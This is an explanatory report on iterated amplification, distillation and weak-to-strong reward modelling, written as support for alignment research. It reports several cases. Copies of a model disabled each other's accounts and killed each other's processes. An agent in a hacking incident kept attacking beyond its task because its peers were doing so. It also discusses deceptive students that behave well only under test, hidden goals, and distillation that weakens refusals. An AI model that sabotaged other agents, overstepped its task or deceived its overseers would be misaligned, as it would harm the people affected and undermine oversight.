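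In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Each was doing what its user had asked, yet they were soon disabling each other's accounts and running scripts to kill each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or never ended. A planner would give her copies a common goal, so this conflict is less likely in iterated amplification. It could still arise in a milder form if one copy had to cut costs and another to improve punctuality.

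Being in a group can also weaken a member's restraint. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Großmann concludes that alignment "does not generally compose". Aligning whole groups instead would only move the problem, since an aligned group can still do harm when it deals with people and institutions. Großmann's conclusion is well supported if it means only that aligned members don't guarantee an aligned group. It doesn't imply that groups usually go wrong, and the results for Opus 4.5 are evidence that better training can remove much of the difference.

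### Reviewers with the power to block

Human institutions often get acceptable results from people who are not especially trustworthy by separating their duties and making them check each other. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that teams of AI agents could do the same. This would reverse Yudkowsky's objection, because if a group's behaviour depends on more than its members, a good structure might make the group more reliable than they are.

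Waites built a system for writing documents in which one agent, the Composer, drafts a text from a set of sources. A second agent, the Corroborator, compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. Drafts that pass go to a Critic, which scores their quality from 0 to 100 but has no access to the sources. The software enforces this restriction, so no instruction can get around it. The system accepts drafts that score 85 or higher.

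Across 474 projects, the Corroborator rejected 52% of the documents it checked. Among the 98 projects that went through full review, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. In one case, the Composer had to write a literature review from only a list of search results. It first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected, and then produced a bare bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28. Finally, it refused to invent anything and offered four alternatives, which the Critic scored at 85.

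These figures don't show that the structure made the system reliable. A Corroborator that decided by coin toss would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents, which Waites treats as a sign of genuine quality control. No independent judge checked the Corroborator's verdicts. The scores also rise partly because the system keeps revising a draft until the Critic approves it, and this kind of selection can favour whatever a judge overrates.

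The study did not compare the system with a single agent or with a team whose members could see everything. People supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself. It had also read theories of institutional design, which may explain why the Critic praised the refusal as the institution "working correctly". Waites says the observations justify controlled experiments but are not definitive evidence.

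The design does suggest a remedy for one of the failures that Shen and colleagues observed. Their consultancy agents could ignore a colleague who objected, whereas the Composer had to address the Corroborator's objections before a draft could pass. A planner could similarly give one copy the whole plan and a list of the city's constraints, and accept only what that copy had approved.

Such a copy would need something to check the plan against. The Corroborator had source documents, and a list of constraints would serve the same purpose for costs, safety rules or access to a clinic. The list would help less in judging whether a plan quietly left the city with less control over its own trains. A reviewer that could not follow the team's reasoning would be like the person in the Chinese room.

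## Does distillation pass alignment on?

Premise 3 of the argument by induction is that a student trained to replace a benign planner's team will also be benign. Training can't check this directly, because it compares the student's answers with the team's, not the aims behind them.

Suppose the team has chosen between transit designs for 1,000 cities. It always picked the design that served residents best, which in every case also had the most passengers. One student learns to serve residents, and another learns to maximise passenger numbers. Both match the team's choices in all 1,000 cities. They first disagree in a city where the busiest design would cut off a clinic.

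### Inner alignment

Hubinger splits the problem into outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* is about whether people would like the result if a model pursued what its training rewards. *Inner alignment* is about whether training produces a model that pursues that objective, rather than some other aim that happened to score well. A team with excellent judgement takes care of outer alignment, but it doesn't guarantee inner alignment, since only one of the two students above is inner aligned even though both had the same excellent teacher.

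Adding more test questions gives only limited assurance. If a student passes 3,000 questions drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but only on questions of the same kind. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes the same point about adding a safety check to the training itself, where the guarantee holds only on average and no longer applies when the inputs change.

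A student might also behave well because it is being tested. Christiano illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem they get, so the aliens conclude that they are reliable. But the humans may be cooperating only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently once they saw a chance to escape.

### What a perfect copy would require

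In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky said that exact imitation was the part of Christiano's scheme that interested him most. A perfect imitation of a kind planner would act as she would in every situation, including ones that never came up in training. For all practical purposes, it would have her good intentions and no other intentions.

But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Similarly, an AI that imitated people perfectly would need all their abilities as well as its own, and might have to be more intelligent than any of them. The developers would then need a very powerful system with unknown aims before they could start building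 a safe one. In later rounds the student would have to imitate whole teams, which is harder still.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he thought such imitation was implausible and said his approach did not rely on it. According to Yudkowsky, how quickly the guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse depends on the kind of error.

| How the copy differs from the person | What is left of the guarantee |
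|---|---|
| It is exactly like the person, but slightly less intelligent | Most of it |
| Its outputs are numerically close to the person's | Very little, if something clever chooses the differences |
| No human judge can tell it from a person | Nothing about any flaw that people can't detect |

The second row covers a hundred-page engineering report that differs from the planner's only in one digit of a bridge's load limit. The two reports are almost identical by most measures of distance.

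Comparing the copy with real people might not expose a dishonest one either. Yudkowsky imagined a team that exchanges a quadrillion messages, in which fakes in place of a billion of them could corrupt the result. A dishonest imitator has to predict the honest messages nearly as well as an honest one does, and to make room for the fakes it gives up only a millionth of its probability. Each comparison with a real person therefore lowers the odds that it is dishonest by one part in a million. A million comparisons lower them by a factor of only

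1 / (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 2.7

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million comparisons. If each comparison takes a person a day of thought, the total is about 19,000 years of work. Christiano's best guess was that better mathematics could cut this to a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor, and he was more worried about other parts of the problem.

### Does imitating a planner create a planner?

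David Krueger raised a different concern about imitation in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well has probably learned its own planning process. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and an ideal planner may be simpler to represent than a human one. For example, "take the shortest route" is a shorter rule than "take the shortest route, but overestimate hills and avoid the street where you once had an accident". A student might therefore learn to plan better than a human while pursuing a goal that only approximates the human's. Krueger allowed that the approximation might be good enough and the mistakes fairly harmless.

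*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments, including this one, that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Christiano has also given a simple reason to think imitation is safer than learning from reward, which is that an imitator won't deliberately do things that the person it imitates wouldn't do.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion gives iterated amplification less support than it may seem to. It concerns models that imitate people, but after the first round the student imitates a team of mostly models. It also doesn't cover distillation by approval, which Christiano said he preferred.

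### X and only X

Yudkowsky expected a student that is not an exact copy to run into what he called the *X-and-only-X* problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test for this behavior, X, by running the program on many scrambled cubes and counting its moves. Now suppose an AI writes a program that solves every cube but also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals. The program still gets full marks despite this extra behavior, Y.

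The developers want a program built for X and nothing else. They have no simple test for this, because they would have to think of every other thing Y that the program might be built for. A careful team therefore has to solve a new problem before it starts training, a step that a careless team can skip by just rewarding X.

Christiano described the cause slightly differently. Training selects the AI only for X, but a good way to get X may be to produce an AI that pursues Y. That AI will then write programs that serve both X and Y. For the planner, X might be a report she approves of, and Y might be making the city more dependent on the system that wrote the report.

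Christiano proposed two defences. *Informed oversight* is meant to reveal when an action serves a harmful purpose. Methods for improving *worst-case performance* are meant to find situations where the model would behave badly, or show that there are none. Both need an overseer more capable than the student, which amplification is supposed to supply. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if either defence turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

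If the defences work, the student can be a poor copy and still be aligned. Christiano expected such students to make many mistakes, and wanted a scheme in which "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment".

### Informed oversight

The goal of informed oversight is for the overseer to know everything the student knows about whether its action is good. Looking at the action alone is often not enough. In Christiano's example, an AI makes a painting, and the overseer has to know which other paintings the AI drew on to judge whether it is original. The overseer can check the record if the AI looks paintings up in an external memory, but there is no such record if the AI has memorised them in its weights.

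He suggested training a second model that shares weights with the student and explains the student's decisions. Because both would draw on the same internal knowledge, the explainer might be able to report that the student had copied a painting, or that it had predicted a contract clause would go unnoticed. The overseer would use these explanations when scoring the student's actions.

If the overseer gave a low score to anything it didn't understand, as one commenter suggested, it would reject some actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. For example, after training on thousands of designs, the student may suggest moving a station 200 metres because similar layouts have succeeded, even though no one can say why. Rejecting all such suggestions would give up much of what makes the student useful. More amplification may not fix this, because by the time the overseer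 can explain today's suggestions, the student will be making more sophisticated ones.

Another commenter worried about attacks that the student never intends. Training might reinforce a way of thinking that scores well because it happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. An explanation of the student's thoughts would then contain no plan to deceive. In reply, someone proposed saving versions of the student throughout training. When an overseer finds a problem, it can search back for the last acceptable version and retrain from there. By halving the range each time, it could search 1,000 versions with about ten inspections. The proposal assumes that training changes the model gradually and that the overseer can recognise the problem.

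Hubinger describes a version in which the team inspects the student whenever the team changes. This keeps the overseer at least as strong as any team the student has learned to copy. The student could still become stronger than those teams if it found a more efficient way to produce their answers. Even an overseer stronger than the student might miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a simpler property, *myopia*. A myopic student chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the team would say, rather than by the answer's consequences, so it has no reason to mislead its overseer for later advantage.

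### Planning for the worst case

In February 2018 Christiano listed three approaches to improving worst-case performance. He wanted to rule out malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence against people, but not ordinary mistakes.

**Adversarial training** uses a second system to search for inputs that make the student fail catastrophically. The developers add those inputs to the training data and repeat. But some failures are always harder to find than others. In Christiano's example, the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would find 23 failures, and a thousand times as much searching would find only ten more. The remaining failures may occur once the system is in use.

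**Verification** aims to prove mathematically that no input leads to bad behaviour. A proof needs an exact specification of "bad", which nobody has for transit plans. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification and proving that the fast student never does anything this model would classify as catastrophic. If the first such model could be trusted, each round could provide the specification for the next. A commenter pointed out that most verification methods assume a specification that is quick to evaluate, and that this one would take a lot of computation.

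**Transparency** means examining the student's internal workings. Christiano is hopeful because training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A malign plan needs intelligence, so the parts behind it should be active on the training data, where overseers can look for them. But if developers keep retraining the model to remove every failure they can see, only the failures they can't see may remain. He advised treating a single catastrophic failure found this way as a near miss and seriously reworking the project.

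None of these methods was close to a guarantee, and Christiano called worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning machine learning systems might be impossible.

### The price of a safe step

A distillation step that people can trust might be too slow or too weak to compete. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* called making distillation safe the hardest part of the scheme. Developers who must be able to verify, inspect or explain the result have fewer models and training methods to choose from than developers who ignore safety, so their best model will probably be worse.

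The commenter imagined OpenAI building a general AI agent as fast as it could, and asked how much longer it would take to build an aligned one using iterated amplification.

| Time needed, compared with the unrestricted agent | Commenter's probability that it would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times as long | 3% |
| Twice as long | 5% |
| 10 times as long | 30% |
| 100 times as long | 60% |

These guesses come from one commenter and apply to a narrow version of the scheme, in which distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever makes it safe. The commenter knew of no strong evidence either way, and concluded that the method would need governments to help hold back less careful developers. Yudkowsky was more optimistic about the delay in general, and thought alignment work might plausibly add two years. Even a small slowdown factor matters, because Christiano thought a method that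 slowed computation tenfold would be "almost totally doomed".

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student might fail to copy some of its teacher's traits, but it can also copy traits that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is told to love cats and think about them all the time. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. After training, the student is more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

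The effect can be large. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, training a model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues saw it only when teacher and student started from the same base model, and they offered a mathematical reason. Let δ be the change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. For small changes, the teacher's number predictions differ from the base model's by Jδ, where the matrix J records how each weight affects those predictions. A student that starts from the same base and takes one training step towards them, measured by squared error, changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

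δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so if the teacher's numbers differ at all from the base model's, learning them moves the student some way along the teacher's whole change, including the part that concerns cats. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this proof covers only steps near the shared starting point. Over a long training run, or with a teacher that has moved far from that point, the student may drift in another direction.

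Later experiments have weakened this condition but not overturned it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers generated by biased teachers and compared them with control students whose teachers had no bias. They counted a student as a success if it beat every control.

| What teacher and student have in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
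|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| The same initial weights, but a different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the same architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four rates were far above chance, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, but the typical effect without one was small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the preference to a single direction in the model's internal activity, and removing that direction from the training data prevented the transfer. One likely reason for the small effect is that the same direction may represent something else, or nothing, in a different model.

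Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared when they trained only a small add-on to the student's weights (a common shortcut called LoRA) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the student's system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

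Another of their results is more troubling for anyone choosing a teacher, because it shows that teachers with similar preferences can pass them on to different degrees. They trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents that varied in where the preference appeared. Teachers trained on documents with the preference at the start preferred bears about as strongly as those trained with it at the end, but passed on much less of the preference.

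Distillation by approval has the same problem. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The student never saw the judge's writing, but in 17 of 48 conditions its preferences moved towards that animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by several per cent. Judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced their students. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges from a different model family.

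In iterated amplification, the copies in the team and the student that replaces them would often share a base model, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that do. Reading the team's reports for signs of bad aims would then be a poor way to filter out those traits. Developers could use a different base model in each round, but that would also block any good traits that pass the same way.

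### What happens over many rounds?

These experiments cover one round of training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeated the process in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* to see whether a trait would grow from one model to the next. An operation is idempotent if doing it again changes nothing.

The researchers seeded models with one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone they called bliss, contempt for humanity and general misalignment. Each seeded model generated data to train a new model, which generated data for the next, and so on. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth round or later.

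Under supervised training, in which the new model copies its predecessor's answers, traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough data, bliss lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Superstitious optimism grew in a run with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it faded almost to zero by the sixth round. When Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times with new random numbers, the trait never grew. They also trained models on free-form documents, using three of the traits, and found amplification in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth usually ruined the model as well, and the most superstitious one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

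The result was different with preference training, where the new model learned to favour its predecessor's answers over those of the original, unseeded model. When each round continued from the previous model's weights, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Sentences got shorter, but answers stayed fairly coherent, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

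When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. It survived in only one configuration, where it stopped after the second round. With restarts, only the training data carries anything forward, so each new model has to learn a trait again. Suppose the original model scores 20 for some trait, and a round of preference training can raise a model's score by ten points. Starting each model from its predecessor can raise the score to 30, then 40, then 50, but always starting from the original can't raise it past 30, however many rounds there are.

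Christiano's collapsed version, in which one agent keeps learning from judgements that it helps to make, resembles the continuous case, while his sequence of separate agents could restart each time. But Roe and colleagues used small datasets and an artificial rule that always favoured the latest model. Their experiment also had no equivalent of a planner who could notice the flattery and mark it down.

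### Good traits can fade too

Roe and colleagues consider their supervised results reassuring because most of the traits they studied were ones nobody would want to spread. But nothing in the training distinguishes contempt for humanity from corrigibility, so if copying weakens contempt, it may also weaken corrigibility.

This has already happened to one good trait in a single round. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to match larger ones on harmless instructions. All the models had already learned to refuse dangerous requests. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on the test where each small model changed most. Chat markers are the hidden symbols that separate the user's words from the model's.

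| Student | Before distillation | After, without chat markers | After, with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The students got better at following instructions, so a developer who looked only at that score would have called the training a success. Harmless questions never require a refusal, so the students had no practice in refusing. Formatting made a large difference, though few people would think of it as a safety decision.

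Distillation weakens some good traits but not others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. When told to protect private information in one test, the distilled models leaked it 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the others. On ordinary prompts, though, the distilled models produced stereotypes about twice as often. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that researchers should say which of a teacher's abilities matter and measure whether the distilled model keeps each one.

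For iterated amplification, that would mean testing every new model for corrigibility as well as for good answers, using questions that give it a reason to be incorrigible. The planner could ask for a timetable in a case where the easiest solution removes a decision from the city's control, and check whether the model tells her. If corrigibility had weakened, she could add more examples of it before the next round. Restarting from the original model would stop flattery from building up, but each new model would have to learn corrigibility again from whatever examples the last team had provided.

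## How well do weaker models train stronger reward models?

In iterated amplification, a new model learns from a team that should be more capable than it is. Since 2023, researchers have also tested a harder arrangement, in which one weak model labels the data and a stronger model trains on those labels. They hope for *weak-to-strong generalisation*, where the stronger model outperforms the weak one. If this worked well for reward models, each one could label the training data for a more capable successor, and people would have to check only the first.

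A reward model trained by a weaker model might predict people's preferences more accurately than the weaker model does, but a policy trained on its scores wouldn't necessarily behave better. An ordinary accuracy test may contain very few of the answers that the reward model scores too highly and that a policy finds in training.

### Measuring the gap

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual way of measuring progress. They train three models:

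1. The weak supervisor is a small model that learns from correct labels, then labels a new set of examples.
2. The strong student is a larger model that learns only from the weak supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is the same larger model, but it learns from correct labels.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes:

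PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose a weak reward model predicts people's choices 65% of the time and the ceiling is 75%. A student that predicts them 66% of the time has closed one point of the ten-point gap, so its PGR is 10%. The PGR would be 0% if the student only matched the weak model and 100% if it matched the ceiling.

The weak supervisor stands in for a person, and the strong student for a future model that is more capable than people. Researchers can run the experiment today because they have the correct labels, which they hide from the student and use only to grade it.

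### Why a student can outperform its teacher

Training rewards the student for copying its supervisor, including its mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that could represent the supervisor's behaviour exactly would copy it perfectly, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero.

A large language model has already learned a great deal from its training text, and it may be able to tell a good answer from a bad one before it sees any labels. The labels then only have to indicate which qualities of an answer the developers care about, among the many the model can already detect. Imperfect labels may be enough for that.

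The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes also matters. Suppose an assistant compares 1,000 pairs of transit reports and picks the worse report in 350 of them. If those mistakes are random, a student that learns the pattern in the labels will mostly not repeat them. But if the assistant made them by always choosing the longer report, the student can easily learn to do the same.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, cite a 2024 analysis by Charikar and colleagues that ties the student's gain to its *misfit*, which is how far it still differs from the weak labels after training. When errors are average squared differences, simple geometry gives a bound of this kind:

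student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the student still differs from the supervisor by 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07.

This can be seen by picturing everything the student could learn as a region that contains the truth. The weak labels are a point outside it, and training moves the student to the nearest point inside. If the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the lines from the student to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

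The bound is appealing because developers can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers. But it assumes that the student can represent the true function and that the set of functions it can represent is convex. That set is convex if developers train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network, but generally not if they train the whole network. The bound also assumes squared error, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons, using a different loss.

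### Reward models did worst

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The table shows how much of the gap students recovered when they simply trained on the weak labels.

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | One of two possible answers | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
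| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two replies people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The student models outperformed their weaker supervisors in almost every case, but did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to current alignment methods. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback alone would probably work poorly for models more capable than people.

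They also tried bootstrapping through two models of intermediate size, training each model on labels from the next smaller one rather than training the largest directly on the smallest one's labels. This clearly helped on chess puzzles, especially with larger students. In preliminary experiments, it helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling.

Their explanation is that bootstrapping replaces one large gap with several small ones, so it should help when small gaps are easier to cross. In chess, PGR fell as the gap grew, so small gaps were easier. In reward modelling, PGR was about equally low at every gap size.

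Suppose models of four sizes would score 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% with correct labels, but each model after the first is trained on labels from the one before it. If each step recovers 40% of the gap between the labeling model's score and the score the new model would reach with correct labels, the three trained models score 62%, 65.2% and 69.1%. The chain then recovers 61% of the gap between 60% and 75%. If each step recovers only 10%, the chain recovers 19%.

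Even 19% would be better than the 10% from a single large step, but reward models showed no improvement. The arithmetic assumes that a student teaches as well as any other model with the same score. One possible reason this assumption fails is that a student passes on the mistakes it copied as well as its own.

There is good evidence that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. On all three tasks, they agreed with their supervisors more often than they would have by learning only the correct pattern. In the earlier example, a student could rise from 65% to 66% accuracy by correcting 12% of its supervisor's mistakes and getting 5% of the supervisor's correct answers wrong.

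When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR for reward modelling by about five percentage points, but finding the peak requires the correct labels. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

Burns and colleagues reduced copying with an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward models, the best method was to first train the student to predict the text of the comparison data, without any labels, but the student still fell far short of the ceiling.

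Future models may copy people's mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's, because their pretraining will include so much human writing. These students also had an advantage that future ones may lack, because their pretraining text already contained many examples of good human-level judgement.

This study covers only the accuracy of reward models. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy on any of them.

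### Gains on one dataset and not another

Later methods have come much closer to the ceiling, but usually in tests that resemble the training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each student on the dataset it was trained on and the other two of the same kind.

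The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on one of the helpfulness datasets, HelpSteer3. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student trained on its labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

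The plain student predicted three-quarters of people's choices on its own dataset but did barely better than guessing on Anthropic's. This matters for bootstrapping because in each round, the more capable policy will write some answers unlike any that the previous reward model learned from.

Le and colleagues conclude that good performance on the training dataset doesn't rule out failure on others. In their results, weak labels are only a small part of the reason for that failure. The plain student still outperformed its supervisor in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. On average, it scored 6.4 percentage points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the dataset used in the test. A student trained on correct labels from the original dataset would still have been 5.2 points behind, so the weak labels account for only about 1.2 points of the gap.

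Much of the loss may come from differences between the datasets. Requests in HelpSteer3 are more than three times as long as those in Anthropic's dataset. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, while those in the other two come from people. A reward model can learn the preferences of one set of raters perfectly and still mispredict those of another.

The remedy that Le and colleagues propose, called ANCHOR, rests on the idea that training on weak labels can damage what the strong model already knows. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and add a penalty that grows as the student's internal activity moves away from the copy's:

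total loss = error on the weak labels + λ × distance from the original model

With λ set to 0.0001, the student can still learn from the labels but is penalized for changing more than it has to. Training takes about 14% longer. Across all tests on unfamiliar data, the part of the gap due to weak labels shrank from about 1.2 points to 0.2. The method did not always help. When a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored student scored 56.8% on Anthropic's dataset, below its weak supervisor's 59.4%. But a strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored only 58.4% there, so better labels would not have solved the problem.

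These results also show how misleading PGR can be when the supervisor and the ceiling have similar accuracy. On Anthropic's dataset, the Qwen supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling 71.31%, a gap of 0.26 points. The plain student scored 71.50%, a PGR of 173%, and the anchored student scored 73.80%, a PGR of over 1,000%. With 2,332 test comparisons, chance alone can easily move each score by about one point, nearly four times the gap. Raw accuracies are more informative in these cases.

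Le and colleagues ran one test that comes closer to measuring behaviour. Each reward model picked the best of four answers to a request from UltraFeedback, where a random choice would be right 25% of the time. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 were right 45.2% of the time without anchoring and 48.9% with it. This test puts far less pressure on a reward model than training a policy on its scores, which Le and colleagues left for future work.

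### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows why a reward model's accuracy isn't enough to predict how a policy will behave. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgment as text, sometimes after reasoning about it. The study used such models, with 4 billion parameters, as judges to train policies of the same size, then used a separate "gold" standard to give the policies Elo ratings. Some judges had extra training in judging, and others were ready-made models.

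Policies reached higher peak ratings with trained judges than with ready-made ones. When the judges answered without reasoning, the peak was 961 with a trained judge and 476 with a ready-made one. But when the judges reasoned first, the policy with the trained judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501, by which point the policy with the ready-made judge had reached 542.

On the usual Elo scale, a fall of 302 points means the later policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with its earlier version. This is the rise and fall of over-optimisation again, and the judge with extra training lost its advantage as the policy kept learning. In another experiment, the study compared versions of one judge saved at different points in its training. The version that scored best on a fixed accuracy test did not train the best policy.

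A higher performance gap recovered (PGR) is useful evidence about a reward model, but developers still have to train a policy to find out how the reward model's remaining errors affect it.

### Giving the judge a critic

Christiano proposes giving a weak judge help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a small version of this with language models. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the strong model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the same kind of argument without a critic.

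The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's score. The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Strong model | Judge | Problems | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | +14.0 points |
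| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. The last two changes are small enough to be chance.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. The three judges that benefited worked through the problem themselves in almost every case the researchers reviewed, while the others tended to summarise the argument. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. The evidence comes from only five pairs of models, so these conditions are a plausible explanation rather than an established rule.

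Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. At least on programming problems, a second advocate for the solution helped less than a critic, so the gain was not simply due to extra computation.

This is a form of amplification, because another model helps the judge reach its verdict. It most closely resembles Christiano's collapsed version, since the helper is a copy of the model the judge is supposed to oversee. Both carry the risk that the helper's advice is misleading.

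In the three successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. This was the most useful effect for reward modelling, because approving a mistake teaches a policy to repeat it, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds some reward. But the study measured label quality and did not train a policy on the labels.

### A weak model as the critic

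Jin and colleagues reversed the roles by having a weaker model comment on a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. The weak model can help just by pointing out that the answer ignores one of the conditions in the question, without knowing the right answer or even identifying the mistake.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the strong model's success rate rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On competition mathematics, another strong model's success rate rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, although its critic could solve only 40% of the problems.

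Some of this improvement probably comes from the model having a second try. On IFEval, the strong model found at least one acceptable answer in 16 attempts 77.8% of the time by itself and 90.8% of the time with critiques. The figure was still 88.0% when Jin and colleagues reused a critique that had made a correct answer worse, wherever they could find one. Having the model revise its answers without any critique would show how much the critiques contribute.

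The strong model was then trained to give the improved answers without the critic. At each step, it learns to match the predictions it would make if it could see the critique. This is amplification followed by distillation, where the amplified system is the strong model working with its critic. The strong model's average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval and from 38.2% to 42.7% on a set of 121 science questions.

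Unlike the debate study, this experiment trained a policy and measured its behaviour. But it kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so the training also relied on an answer key. The quoted scores are the highest the model reached at any point in training, measured on the same questions used to report the result. By the last round of training, the science score had fallen back to 39.3%.

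### Combining several weak supervisors

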